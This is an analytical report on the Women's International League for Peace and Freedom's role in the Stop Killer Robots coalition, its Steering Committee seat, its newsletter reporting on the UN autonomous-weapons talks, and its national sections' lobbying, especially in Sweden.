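# WILPF and Reaching Critical Will in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

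## How WILPF joined the campaign and its leadership, 2012 to 2024

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) is a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915, with national sections in many countries. Its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, monitors UN disarmament meetings, publishes reports on them and lobbies the diplomats who attend. Since late 2012 WILPF has belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapon systems. WILPF also sat on the coalition's governing body, the Steering Committee, until 2024.

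An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Campaigners call it a killer robot. Ordinary armed drones fall outside this definition. Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems* explains that human operators fly a drone by remote control, choose its targets and decide when to fire, whereas an autonomous weapon would choose targets and fire on its own, using its sensors and programming. At its launch in April 2013, the campaign called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons. It had 48 member organisations in 23 countries by November 2013, and 301 in 76 countries by the end of 2025.

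### The UN talks, 2013 to 2026

The campaign has aimed most of its lobbying at the UN, where governments first debated killer robots in May 2013. Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council in which he asked states to adopt national moratoria on the weapons. Of the twenty states that spoke, only the United Kingdom openly opposed a ban.

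On 15 November 2013, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts on killer robots in 2014. The CCW is a treaty whose protocols restrict or prohibit particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection would have blocked the proposal. In *Our first year of campaigning* (2013), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots conceded that the mandate looked "underwhelming and unambitious" on paper, but welcomed it as the start of a process that it was convinced would end in a treaty.

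Informal expert meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), took over from 2017. The consensus rule now worked against the campaign, because a few states could block a treaty even if most supported it. In *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond*, Acheson (2025) wrote that most countries favoured a treaty but a handful had blocked any progress in the GGE, and named Russia, Israel, the United States, Australia, South Korea and India. This is a campaigner's account, since Ray Acheson directs Reaching Critical Will, but it fits the coalition's own tally of government positions. In its *Annual Report 2023*, Stop Killer Robots counted 117 states in favour of negotiating a legally binding instrument by March 2024, up from 90 a year earlier.

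In 2023, Austria and 43 co-sponsors took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. A second resolution, 79/62, followed in December 2024 and provided for informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *December 2024 E-News* (2024) complained that a few highly militarised states had reduced these consultations to two days and kept them out of Geneva. The third resolution, 80/57 of December 2025, sent the matter back to the CCW. It called on the treaty's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

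Support in the First Committee fell slightly each year, from 164 votes to 161 and then, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news* page, to 156, but the margins remained very large. In the full Assembly, 166 states voted for the 2024 resolution and 164 for its successor.

In Geneva, meanwhile, the GGE's chair had been revising a draft of possible treaty elements, which delegates call the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on that draft. Four more states joined them in November. Stop Killer Robots' executive director wrote in the campaign's *Annual Report 2025* that "the majority of States" had expressed such readiness, but 46 is well under half of the CCW's membership, which already had 117 members in 2013.

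The GGE ended its work with a final report at its last meeting, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The CCW's Review Conference then had to decide what should follow. On 21 November, governments at the conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. The campaign therefore has the drafting process it had lobbied for since 2013, but no assurance that the process will lead to a treaty.

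### Was WILPF a founding member?

Reaching Critical Will has called WILPF "a founding member" of the campaign, and Acheson wrote in 2025 that WILPF joined "at its founding". The campaign's earliest documents give a slightly different order of events.

Representatives of seven NGOs met in New York on 19 October 2012 and agreed to set up the campaign, with themselves as its Steering Committee:

- Human Rights Watch
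- Article 36, a British group that works on the harm weapons cause
- the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a body of scientists, lawyers and philosophers
- IKV Pax Christi, a Dutch peace organisation now called PAX
- Mines Action Canada
- the Nobel Women's Initiative
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs

WILPF did not attend the New York meeting. It joined the committee "not long after", in the campaign's words, as did the Association for Aid and Relief Japan (AAR Japan). WILPF US's *The Campaign to Fight Killer Robots* gives the date WILPF joined as December 2012, about two months after the meeting. The statement for the campaign's public launch in London on 23 April 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), lists WILPF among the nine Steering Committee members.

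Whether WILPF was present from the start therefore depends on which event counts as the founding. The campaign now says it formed in October 2012 and launched in 2013. Its *Annual Report 2020*, however, described the campaign as "established in 2013", and if that date is used, WILPF was present from the start.

The same 2020 annual report seems to use "founding" to mean little more than "on the Steering Committee". It describes the committee as "10 founding organizations" and includes Amnesty International and Seguridad Humana en Latinoamérica y el Caribe (SEHLAC), a Latin American network. Neither was among the seven founders at the New York meeting, and neither was on the committee at the launch. *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (Wareham, 2013) marks Amnesty as a campaign member at a gathering the day before the launch, where an Amnesty official pledged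 the organisation's support, but Amnesty joined the committee later. *Steering Committee members* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018), a list from October of that year, includes both Amnesty and SEHLAC.

The campaign has used the word "co-founder" more strictly, giving that title in its annual reports to Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada, all of which belonged to the original seven. WILPF is best described as an early member that began helping to govern the campaign before its public launch. Calling it a "founding member" is defensible only if the term refers to the launch, because WILPF did not help to create the coalition in New York.

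WILPF also had a low profile at the launch. The campaign offered journalists nine spokespeople and technical experts from Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36 and the Nobel Women's Initiative. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch credited two of his colleagues and one person from Article 36 with organising the previous day's conference. Staff from several Steering Committee organisations ran its workshops, and nobody from WILPF is on the agenda.

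WILPF is also missing from the list of participants, but that list is evidently incomplete, because WILPF's US section published a photograph of Beatrice Fihn, then Reaching Critical Will's programme manager, at the conference.

A month later, in May 2013, WILPF organised the first activity it reported as its own, a side event in Geneva when Heyns took his report to the Human Rights Council. Side events are informal meetings that NGOs and governments hold alongside official UN sessions. WILPF US told members that WILPF had joined the campaign as a whole, that national sections did not need to sign up, and that anyone who wanted to do more should write to Fihn.

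### What a seat on the Steering Committee involved

The Steering Committee is the campaign's "principal leadership and decision-making body". According to the campaign's reports for both 2020 and 2023, the committee governs coalition membership, small grants to member organisations, finance and staffing, and gives guidance on policy and strategy. The campaign took in about 1.16 million US dollars in the year to March 2021.

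Reaching Critical Will's staff filled WILPF's seat on the committee from the beginning, and the 2018 list still described them as leading WILPF's participation. It is much harder to establish how they used the seat. The campaign's annual reports describe the committee's responsibilities but not its deliberations. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page, the campaign supplies the committee's terms of reference, which cover its selection process, mandate and decision-making, only on request. As a committee member, WILPF had a say in the campaign's money, staffing and policy for over a decade, but membership alone does not show that it was responsible for any particular decision.

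Other members were more involved in the daily running of the campaign. Human Rights Watch, through Mary Wareham, coordinated it for more than eight years, from the New York meeting until March 2021. Article 36 then took over, under Richard Moyes. The campaign presented the change as a move towards "one voice, many faces", with its own staff taking on more of the leadership and representation. Moyes stepped down in January 2024. For the next year the campaign had no coordinator or director, and the committee's members shared the work of coordinating the staff. Nicole van Rooijen, who had worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross, became executive director in January 2025.

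Other organisations also handled the campaign's money. The campaign was not a legal entity for most of its existence, so Mines Action Canada acted as its legal and fiscal sponsor and received most of its funding. Human Rights Watch sponsored the campaign's charitable giving programme. WILPF held none of these roles. It was one of nine to eleven committee members, and its small disarmament team also covered nuclear weapons and the arms trade.

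### How the seat ended

WILPF stayed on the committee longer than some of the original seven members. The table shows the committee's members as the campaign listed them over time. Dates in March mark the end of the period an annual report covers.

| List | Members | Joined since the previous list | Left since the previous list | WILPF on the committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 9 | – | – | Yes |
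| October 2018 | 11 | Amnesty International, SEHLAC | None | Yes |
| March 2021 | 10 | None | Nobel Women's Initiative | Yes |
| March 2024 | 9 | None | Pugwash Conferences | Yes |
| March 2025 | 9 | Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, Protection | AAR Japan, WILPF | No |
| October 2026 | 12 | Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International, Soka Gakkai International | None | No |

The latest of these lists to include WILPF is in the annual report for April 2023 to March 2024. In its *Annual Report 2024*, which covers the following twelve months, Stop Killer Robots wrote that "2024 saw a change in the governance" and named a committee without WILPF or AAR Japan, which had joined at the same time in 2012. The new members were the Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, a Nigerian youth organisation, and Protection, a disarmament group based in Egypt and France. The report does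 not give the reason for the change or its date.

WILPF has said equally little about leaving the committee. In May 2025 Acheson wrote that Reaching Critical Will "served on the campaign's steering committee for many years". The past tense confirms the departure, but Acheson gave neither a date nor a reason. An older page on Reaching Critical Will's website still lists the programme as a committee member, but the page's newest item dates from April 2020 and the campaign's later lists supersede it.

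Two other things were happening at about the same time, though the timing alone does not make them an explanation. The campaign was between coordinators and was preparing to move its administration from Mines Action Canada to an independent association in Geneva, which began operating in August 2025. Reaching Critical Will was also short of money. In December 2024 it told readers that budget cuts "from all quarters" made it hard to keep up its work across international forums. A year later, *December 2025 E-News* (Acheson, 2025) announced that a member of the team would leave in March 2026 because of cuts at WILPF.

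Acheson also represented WILPF on the steering committee of another coalition, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, from 2008 until 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page. Neither WILPF nor Stop Killer Robots has linked any of this to WILPF's Stop Killer Robots seat in the annual reports, newsletters and articles cited here. Those documents do not show whether WILPF resigned, declined to stand again or lost its place in a selection.

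WILPF remained in the coalition. On 14 November 2024 Edwick Madzimure of WILPF Zimbabwe delivered Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the CCW annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 13-15 November* (2024). WILPF (2025) introduced itself to the New York consultations the following May as "a member of the Stop Killer Robots Campaign", and in December 2025 Acheson wrote that Reaching Critical Will was still contributing substantially to the campaign's work. Some national sections are now members in their own right, despite the advice of 2013. Stop Killer Robots' member list has separate entries for WILPF-Germany and WILPF-Kenya.

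The campaign has since advertised for new Steering Committee members, and three more organisations had joined by October 2026. Five of the nine organisations that governed the campaign at its launch remain: Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada and PAX. The two women's organisations among the original nine, WILPF and the Nobel Women's Initiative, have left.

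## How Reaching Critical Will reports on the UN talks

Reaching Critical Will has published accounts of the UN talks since 2013, so WILPF's reporting is easier to examine than its work on the Steering Committee, which left few public records. Most of these accounts appear in the *CCW Report*, a newsletter with news and analysis from CCW meetings. The newsletter had that title by May 2014, when the first expert meeting on autonomous weapons took place, and it reached its fourteenth volume in 2026.

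### What goes into an issue

Reaching Critical Will's staff follow the open meetings, note what delegations say and collect the statements and documents that circulate. Laura Varella, the programme's coordinator, wrote the lead article on the March 2026 session. Ray Acheson has edited and written for the newsletters. Readers can download each issue from the website or subscribe to receive issues by email during meetings.

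An issue usually opens with an editorial. A digest of the debate may follow or form part of the editorial, and other organisations often contribute articles. An issue published before a session consists largely of argument, because there is no debate to report yet.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* of 13 November 2017, the opening day of the GGE's first session, resembled a campaign bulletin. Mary Wareham, then the campaign's coordinator, used the editorial to call for a binding ban and to suggest that states might have to leave "this inconclusive talk shop" to get one. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada described open letters in which more than 100 artificial intelligence (AI) experts in Australia and more than 200 in Canada asked their governments to support a ban. Another item announced two reports by PAX, one a survey of European governments' positions, and the issue advertised a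 campaign briefing for delegates. All three contributors belonged to organisations on the campaign's Steering Committee.

The 2017 masthead identified WILPF as "a steering group member" of the campaign and included a disclaimer that the publication's views were not necessarily those of WILPF or the campaign. The disclaimer was odd because the campaign's coordinator wrote that issue's editorial. In 2019 Reaching Critical Will still told readers that WILPF was a member. By May 2025 the masthead of a sister publication, the *AWS Diplomacy Report*, no longer mentioned the campaign, although WILPF was still a member and the issue carried the campaign's recommendations to states.

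The digests are much drier. On 28 January 2026 the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held an online consultation for observers, who include civil society groups and states outside the CCW. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) lists the chair's changes to each of the five "boxes" of the rolling text, and then the objections. One objection was to a passage that would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair said the wording came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A participant replied that the draft had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency obligations.

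A lobbyist can use this level of detail to see which words governments might still change. It is less useful as a record of who said what, because Acheson attributed the objections only to "some participants" or "one delegation".

The chair's remarks confirm part of this digest. Acheson reported that the new draft replaced "user" with "operator" and "death" with "loss of life", and restored the word "identify" beside "select and engage". The chair described the same changes when opening the GGE's session on 2 March, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Acheson's account appeared five weeks earlier, so it could not have relied on that speech.

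### From daily issues to one after each session

Reaching Critical Will has said that it produces "a daily report at each meeting", and for years it did roughly that. It published six issues for the 2016 expert meeting and six for the five-day GGE session of November 2017. In 2022 it published ten issues, including one on each day from 25 to 29 July (Reaching Critical Will, 2022). At that pace, delegates could read about a debate while the session was still going on.

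Issues then became less frequent. The one on the CCW's annual meeting in 2023 was only the fourth of that year. Reaching Critical Will (2024) published three issues on the GGE the following year, including one on an informal consultation with observers. Reaching Critical Will (2025) published one issue before the March 2025 session and one after it. The slowdown began before the programme told readers about budget cuts in December 2024, so those cuts may not be the reason.

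Reaching Critical Will used the *AWS Diplomacy Report* to cover the General Assembly's consultations in New York in May 2025, which were held outside the CCW. It published one issue on 7 May, five days before the consultations opened, and another on 15 May, two days after they closed. The second is a fuller record of who said what than the January 2026 digest. Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, quoted Sierra Leone, Costa Rica, Malawi, Egypt and others by name, and also recorded that Australia, speaking for 21 states, argued that a process outside the GGE would take the talks backwards. Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States also objected to a parallel track.

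Acheson's summary of the debate is less reliable than the quotations. Near the start of the article, Acheson wrote that "several" participants supported an outright ban on weapons that can target people or that lack meaningful human control. Acheson later wrote that "most participants" were clear that banning all autonomous weapons that can target people was the only solution that respects human rights and dignity, but reported nothing in between to account for the larger number. The difference matters to anyone using the article to measure support for a ban on weapons that target people, which is one of the campaign's central demands.

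### The March 2026 issue

*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) covered the GGE session of 2–6 March 2026. Its lead article, dated 11 March, combines a record of the session with an argument for a treaty, which are not always easy to separate.

Reaching Critical Will describes the procedure factually. From Monday to Wednesday, delegations read through the whole rolling text. On Wednesday night, the chair circulated revisions to the first three boxes. On Thursday morning, delegations discussed the new Box I, which sets out what counts as an autonomous weapon. They spent Thursday afternoon and Friday morning on Box III, which covers prohibitions and obligations specific to these weapons, including human control.

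Varella also counted the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. The number rose from over 40 to over 70 during the week, after a group of African states and others joined the call. Readers can check the first figure against Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, which had named 44 of these states. The March article does not list the newcomers.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) gave the same total in August and added that 66 of the states were members of the CCW. This is not independent confirmation, because WILPF belongs to the coalition. An outside source gives the same number for a different claim. In *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani wrote that over 70 states had supported a binding standard of human control. A government could support such a standard without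 being ready to negotiate on this draft. Varella's version is more likely, because Brazil's joint statement of September 2025 was explicitly about negotiations.

But Varella claimed more than the count showed in writing that "most states are ready to take the next step". Sixty-six states are only about half of the CCW's members, and 70 are just over a third of the UN's.

In the article's most specific piece of diplomatic news, Varella reported that the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella wrote that many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak, but did not name them. Mako and Al-Thani reported the same proposal two months later in nearly the same words, even using the spelling "judgement" in that phrase though they wrote "judgment" everywhere else. They may well have taken it from Varella, so their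 article adds little confirmation.

Mako and Al-Thani did give the American reasons, which Varella left out. The United States holds that the laws of war already require human judgment where it matters, and that no fixed standard of control can suit every weapon and mission. Varella instead presented the refusal in the context of the US government's recent dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude model for fully autonomous weapons. That dispute cannot explain a position the United States had already held for years. The Defense Department adopted its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" in 2012.

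Varella's quotations from Belgium closely match the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, which contains Belgium's warning about a "consensus spree" of deletions and its remark that "this bubble we have built" must produce something with an effect on the real world. Even some awkward grammar is the same, so Varella may have worked from the transcript. If so, the match shows that Varella copied carefully, but the two texts are not independent records of the speech.

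The transcript also shows that Varella's article left out Belgium's arguments that military commanders need a clear framework because they will answer for mistakes, and that the defence industry wants guidance to reduce its legal risks. Those arguments might matter to governments that buy weapons, but Varella kept only Belgium's appeals to the wider world.

Neither Varella nor the UN's transcripts could cover the informal consultations that the chair held on Tuesday and Thursday evenings, which Varella noted took place without civil society. The consultations dealt with central questions, and the chair said in closing the session that Thursday evening's discussion, together with Friday's, had produced "a range of converging ideas" on human involvement. France praised the spirit of compromise it had seen the night before. Reaching Critical Will was therefore absent from part of the bargaining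 over human control, the issue it most wanted to hold governments to account on.

The second half of the article is mainly advocacy. Varella wrote that strong international law prohibiting autonomous weapons had "never been more needed" and urged delegations to launch negotiations at the Review Conference in November. The article cites Stop Killer Robots three times and ends with the campaign's warning of a "dangerous slide towards automated killing", but does not mention that WILPF is a member of the campaign. In the version on WILPF's website, a sentence about "digital dehumanisation" in Iran and Gaza has an opening quotation mark but no closing one, and no attribution. The sentence may also come from the campaign, which uses "digital dehumanisation" to mean machines reducing people to data and then making decisions that harm them.

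### What the coalition gains

Much of the reporting's value to other campaigners comes from the archive that accompanies the newsletters. Reaching Critical Will says in *What we do* that it posts statements and documents "in real-time during conferences" and keeps them online for future research. Its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes working papers and successive versions of the rolling text from November 2024 to September 2025. Campaigners can compare these versions to find out when a phrase was added or removed.

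The UN also posts documents, broadcasts the formal meetings, stores the recordings and now produces automatic transcripts. But it posts a delegation's statement only if the delegation submits it, and its staff do not check the transcripts for accuracy. Reaching Critical Will's archive covers General Assembly votes as well as the CCW, and the campaign's 2024 annual report links to one of its vote records.

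*Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) shows how other members use this material in their lobbying. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) published it shortly before the CCW's previous Review Conference to persuade governments that new law was needed and widely supported. They counted at least 20 individual states in favour, as well as the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. Their sources for these positions were UN audio recordings and, "in some cases", the *CCW Report* of 4 October 2021. They linked to the audio whenever they quoted a government or discussed its statement in detail, and they cited copies of government proposals in Reaching Critical Will's archive.

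Other campaign members also publish in the newsletters just before governments meet. In Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic summarised a new study of the human rights problems with autonomous weapons. In the same issue, Stop Killer Robots asked states to negotiate a treaty by 2026, in a forum where no government could veto progress.

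Campaigners can be blunter in the newsletters, which are not conference documents, than in the meetings. In March 2026 Russia accepted the GGE's rules of procedure on the understanding that NGOs, in both speeches and working papers, would keep to their field of competence and make no accusations against states. In the newsletter's May 2025 editorial, Varella accused six governments by name of consistently blocking negotiations.

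Since 2022, the campaign's research project, Automated Decision Research, has also run a monitor of state positions. The monitor tracks where each government stands on a treaty, so it is the better source for how many states support one. The *CCW Report* follows the argument within a meeting, including which wording a government would or wouldn't accept and what it proposed instead. A state that the monitor lists as supporting a treaty can still try to weaken a paragraph of the draft. Reaching Critical Will also uses the monitor, as when Varella's May 2025 editorial links to it for the claim that most states support a treaty.

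There is less evidence that people outside the coalition rely on the newsletters. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign, so its use of the *CCW Report* is not an outsider's endorsement. Mako and Al-Thani may be outside users if they took the American proposal from Varella, but they did not assess Reaching Critical Will's reporting.

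## Campaigning with other members

WILPF has also lobbied governments alongside other coalition members, at UN meetings and in national capitals. At the UN, one speaker usually presents the coalition's shared position, and member organisations also speak for themselves. For example, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), delivered at the GGE chair's online consultation that January, Human Rights Watch agreed with Stop Killer Robots' remarks and said it would repeat some of them and "add a few of our own".

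### WILPF's part at UN meetings

WILPF delivered the coalition's first statement in any multilateral forum, at the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Christof Heyns first presented the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), which called autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous robotics". Beatrice Fihn of Reaching Critical Will then spoke for the coalition (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013) and mentioned WILPF only as a member. She otherwise presented the coalition's common position that states should carry out Heyns's recommendations, including an immediate moratorium, as a first step towards a treaty banning the weapons.

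Only NGOs with UN consultative status may speak at the Council, which is probably why a coalition launched five weeks earlier needed a member to speak for it. The campaign's list of speakers includes the entry "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots via WILPF".

Fihn had also chaired a side event two days before the debate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' flyer, *Civil society views on the new UN report on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), lists two speakers, Peter Asaro of ICRAC and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. They explained what the campaign thought of the report and what it expected governments to do.

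WILPF US told its members that WILPF had organised this event, but the flyer and WILPF's own account at the time, Reaching Critical Will's *Growing momentum to prevent killer robots*, both name the campaign as the host. The two contacts on the flyer were Fihn and Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, so WILPF probably handled some of the arrangements for the joint event.

According to Wareham (2013), in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, the campaign wanted governments that week to speak in the debate, attend the side event, and work to get Heyns's recommendations into the Council's resolution on extrajudicial killings. About 60 people came to the event. Wareham counted 26 states represented but named only 23.

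The attendance list gives little reason to think the event changed governments' positions. Only eight of the 23 states listed spoke about the weapons two days later. The list includes the United Kingdom, the only state that openly opposed a ban, but not Sierra Leone or Cuba, which both supported a moratorium.

Campaign members Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and IKV Pax Christi also issued their own press statements that week (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Consensus*, 2013). Fihn's statement had urged all countries to set out their policies, while Article 36, a British group, criticized its own government directly. It called the UK's claim that existing rules were sufficient "meaningless and even disingenuous", because neither parliament nor the public had debated the weapons.

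WILPF hosted another briefing for the campaign in June 2014, when Heyns returned to the Council with a new report. WILPF's *Killer Robots Make Their Way to the Human Rights Council* (2014) explains that the briefing was meant to tell the Council about the CCW's first expert meeting, held the month before. The CCW applies only to armed conflict, so it could not deal with police use of the weapons. Heyns spoke this time, and WILPF reported growing concern about autonomous weapons in law enforcement.

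WILPF was one of many organisations campaigning at the CCW. The coalition's delegation to the May 2014 meeting had 40 campaigners from 12 member organisations, according to Pugwash's *Geneva killer robot side event* (2014). WILPF also made its own statement at that meeting. Reaching Critical Will lists eight WILPF statements to CCW meetings between May 2014 and March 2019. WILPF made these at all three informal expert meetings, the 2015 annual meeting, the 2016 Review Conference and three GGE sessions in 2018 and 2019. The list includes no statement from the GGE's first session in November 2017.

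WILPF's speaking role is harder to trace after that. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots named Article 36, Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada and SEHLAC among the members that made statements at the GGE session of September 2020. It did not name WILPF, though the list may not be complete. The campaign had just hired its first government relations manager in Geneva, Ousman Noor, who attended in person and spoke for it. With its own staff in the city, the campaign had less need for a member to speak on its behalf.

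Stop Killer Robots and WILPF, one of its members, still made separate statements at the General Assembly's consultations in New York in May 2025. In the campaign's *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025), the speaker claimed to represent over 270 organisations. Six months earlier, Edwick Madzimure of WILPF's national section in Zimbabwe had delivered the coalition's statement to the CCW's annual meeting, as Reaching Critical Will's staff had done in 2013.

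### Small grants and the national sections

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also pays members to lobby in their own countries. Its small grants programme began in 2018 and distributed about US$1.2 million in seven rounds up to September 2020. For the year to March 2021, the campaign reported 82 grants worth $425,100 in total. The average grant was about $5,200, enough for a workshop or a booklet but not for a permanent campaigner.

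The campaign's reported results for that year include work by two WILPF sections. WILPF Sweden used its first grant to write a 30-page policy paper and won support from the Greens and the Left Party. WILPF Zimbabwe invited 30 women and girls to a national workshop on the weapons, then formed an alliance of women's and youth-led organisations to lobby on the issue.

WILPF sat on the Steering Committee, which oversaw the grants, so its sections were seeking money from a programme their parent organisation helped govern. Other committee members were in a similar position. The campaign's annual report for that year does not give the size of individual grants or explain how the committee handled applications from its own members.

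The Zimbabwean case is based on the campaign's two-line description, which does not name the organisations in the alliance or any official they met. The campaign claimed no change in government policy. The section was still active in 2024, when Madzimure spoke for the coalition in Geneva. The workshop may have helped WILPF Zimbabwe build that role, but the campaign has published nothing that connects the two.

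Later grants to WILPF are difficult to trace. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* records two more rounds of grants, worth $309,200, for national work in 30 countries. These include Cameroon, Ghana, Germany and Zimbabwe, where WILPF has sections, but not Sweden or Kenya. The campaign did not name the recipients.

The same problem affects more recent work. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots sponsored campaigners from Zimbabwe to attend talks in Geneva and New York, but did not say which organisation they came from. Its only Cameroonian example for that year is a youth forum in the Gambia, organised by the Cameroonian and Gambian chapters of another group, World BEYOND War. WILPF-Kenya is on the campaign's member list, but the annual reports for 2020, 2022 and 2025 do not describe any work by the section.

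With the campaign's support, WILPF Sweden published a booklet for the general public, *Grejen med mördarrobotar* (Irsten, 2021), whose title means roughly "The thing about killer robots". Gabriella Irsten, the section's policy officer, drew on work by Human Rights Watch, PAX and other coalition members, including a 2014 study of drone strikes that WILPF had published with Article 36. Irsten also quoted Ayo Ayoola-Amale, the president of WILPF Ghana, and Guy Feugap of WILPF Cameroon, who feared that Africa would become a testing ground for the weapons. The booklet ends with discussion questions and an appeal to join WILPF.

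The campaign's website also offers other Swedish speakers the booklet and an issue of the section's members' magazine, Stop Killer Robots' *Mördarrobotar*. Reaching Critical Will's website offers the coalition's campaigning toolkit alongside WILPF's own guide.

WILPF's outreach to technology workers is much less well documented. Reaching Critical Will has written that it is "working with tech workers and governments" to prevent autonomous weapons, but gives no example of a meeting, letter or joint project with those workers. That sentence alone is not enough evidence to credit WILPF with the coalition's contacts with the industry.

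### Sweden's promise of a "leading role"

The campaign's largest claim about a WILPF section's influence concerned Sweden. After describing the policy paper and the two parties' support, the campaign's 2020 annual report continued, "Following advocacy efforts, the Swedish government announced" that it would take a leading role in work for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The dates don't support the idea that WILPF Sweden's project helped produce this promise, though the order of the report's sentences suggests it did.

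On 12 February 2020 the foreign minister, Ann Linde, told parliament that Sweden was pushing within the CCW for an effective international ban on lethal autonomous weapons "that are incompatible with the requirements of international law". The first grant round of the campaign's reporting year came in May. In its paper, WILPF Sweden criticised the government for being slow to act on Linde's commitment, so the paper must have been finished after the speech.

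The aim predated February. In October 2019 the government's advisory delegation on international law and disarmament had set up a working group to study how Sweden could best pursue an "effective ban". The group's report, Ahlström (2020), shows that Irsten was a member. The Green MP Rasmus Ling had proposed an international ban in *Förbud mot autonoma vapensystem* during the 2018/19 session, so the Greens' support also predated the grant.

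The words "leading role" may date from after February. A second working group, in *Ett effektivt förbud mot dödliga autonoma vapensystem* (Folkrätts- och nedrustningsdelegationen, 2021), summarised what Swedish ministers and diplomats said during 2020, and recorded that Sweden was pushing for, or would lead on, an effective ban. WILPF Sweden's paper might have encouraged the stronger wording. But the summary keeps Linde's condition that the ban would cover only weapons incompatible with international law. The campaign dropped that condition, which made the promise sound much broader than it was.

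The condition mattered because Swedish officials disagreed about which weapons, if any, it would cover. Christer Ahlström, who chaired the first group, concluded that existing law was essentially sufficient. The group could not agree, so Ahlström submitted the report in his own name. The armed forces' representative told the second group that a general ban would be neither effective nor suitable, although the military wanted meaningful human control over its weapons. In its 2020 comments to the GGE, Sweden asked for further analysis of how existing law would apply to future autonomous weapons, according to Österdahl's *Laws on LAWS (Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems)*.

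By then, WILPF Sweden and other groups had been lobbying for years. In July 2013 the heads of WILPF Sweden and the Swedish Fellowship of Reconciliation jointly urged the government to support a moratorium. That September, Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative visited Stockholm and discussed the campaign on a panel with WILPF's secretary-general, Madeleine Rees. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Building awareness in Sweden* reports that Svenska Freds, a Swedish peace organisation, and Civil Rights Defenders were also campaigning. Officials replied that the issue was too new for Sweden to have a policy. These seven years of pressure are a more plausible influence on the 2020 promise than one policy paper, but we cannot separate WILPF's share from that of the other groups.

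The evidence of WILPF's influence is better for the second working group, which met eight times from November 2020. Irsten was the only one of its eleven members from an organisation in the campaign. Most of the others came from ministries, the armed forces and the state's defence research agency. Irsten presented WILPF Sweden's paper to them, along with two pieces of research from the coalition, a WILPF report on gender-based violence and a study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic of possible models for a treaty.

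WILPF Sweden's paper had urged Sweden to make sure that the talks included a gender perspective, and some of the group's advice was similar. The group recommended that Sweden submit a working paper on gender to the CCW, and suggested adding gender analysis to the GGE's guiding principles. Besides Irsten, the Swedish Red Cross's representative had also advocated for this perspective, presenting a report on gender and the laws of war.

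The group's advice on a ban fell well short of the campaign's demands. It advised Sweden to begin with a political declaration and a code of conduct, to seek binding rules later, and to look outside the CCW only if the talks there failed. All the members, including Irsten, endorsed the report but acknowledged that they had not agreed on everything. At the time, the campaign was telling its supporters that the CCW looked "unlikely to deliver a credible outcome".

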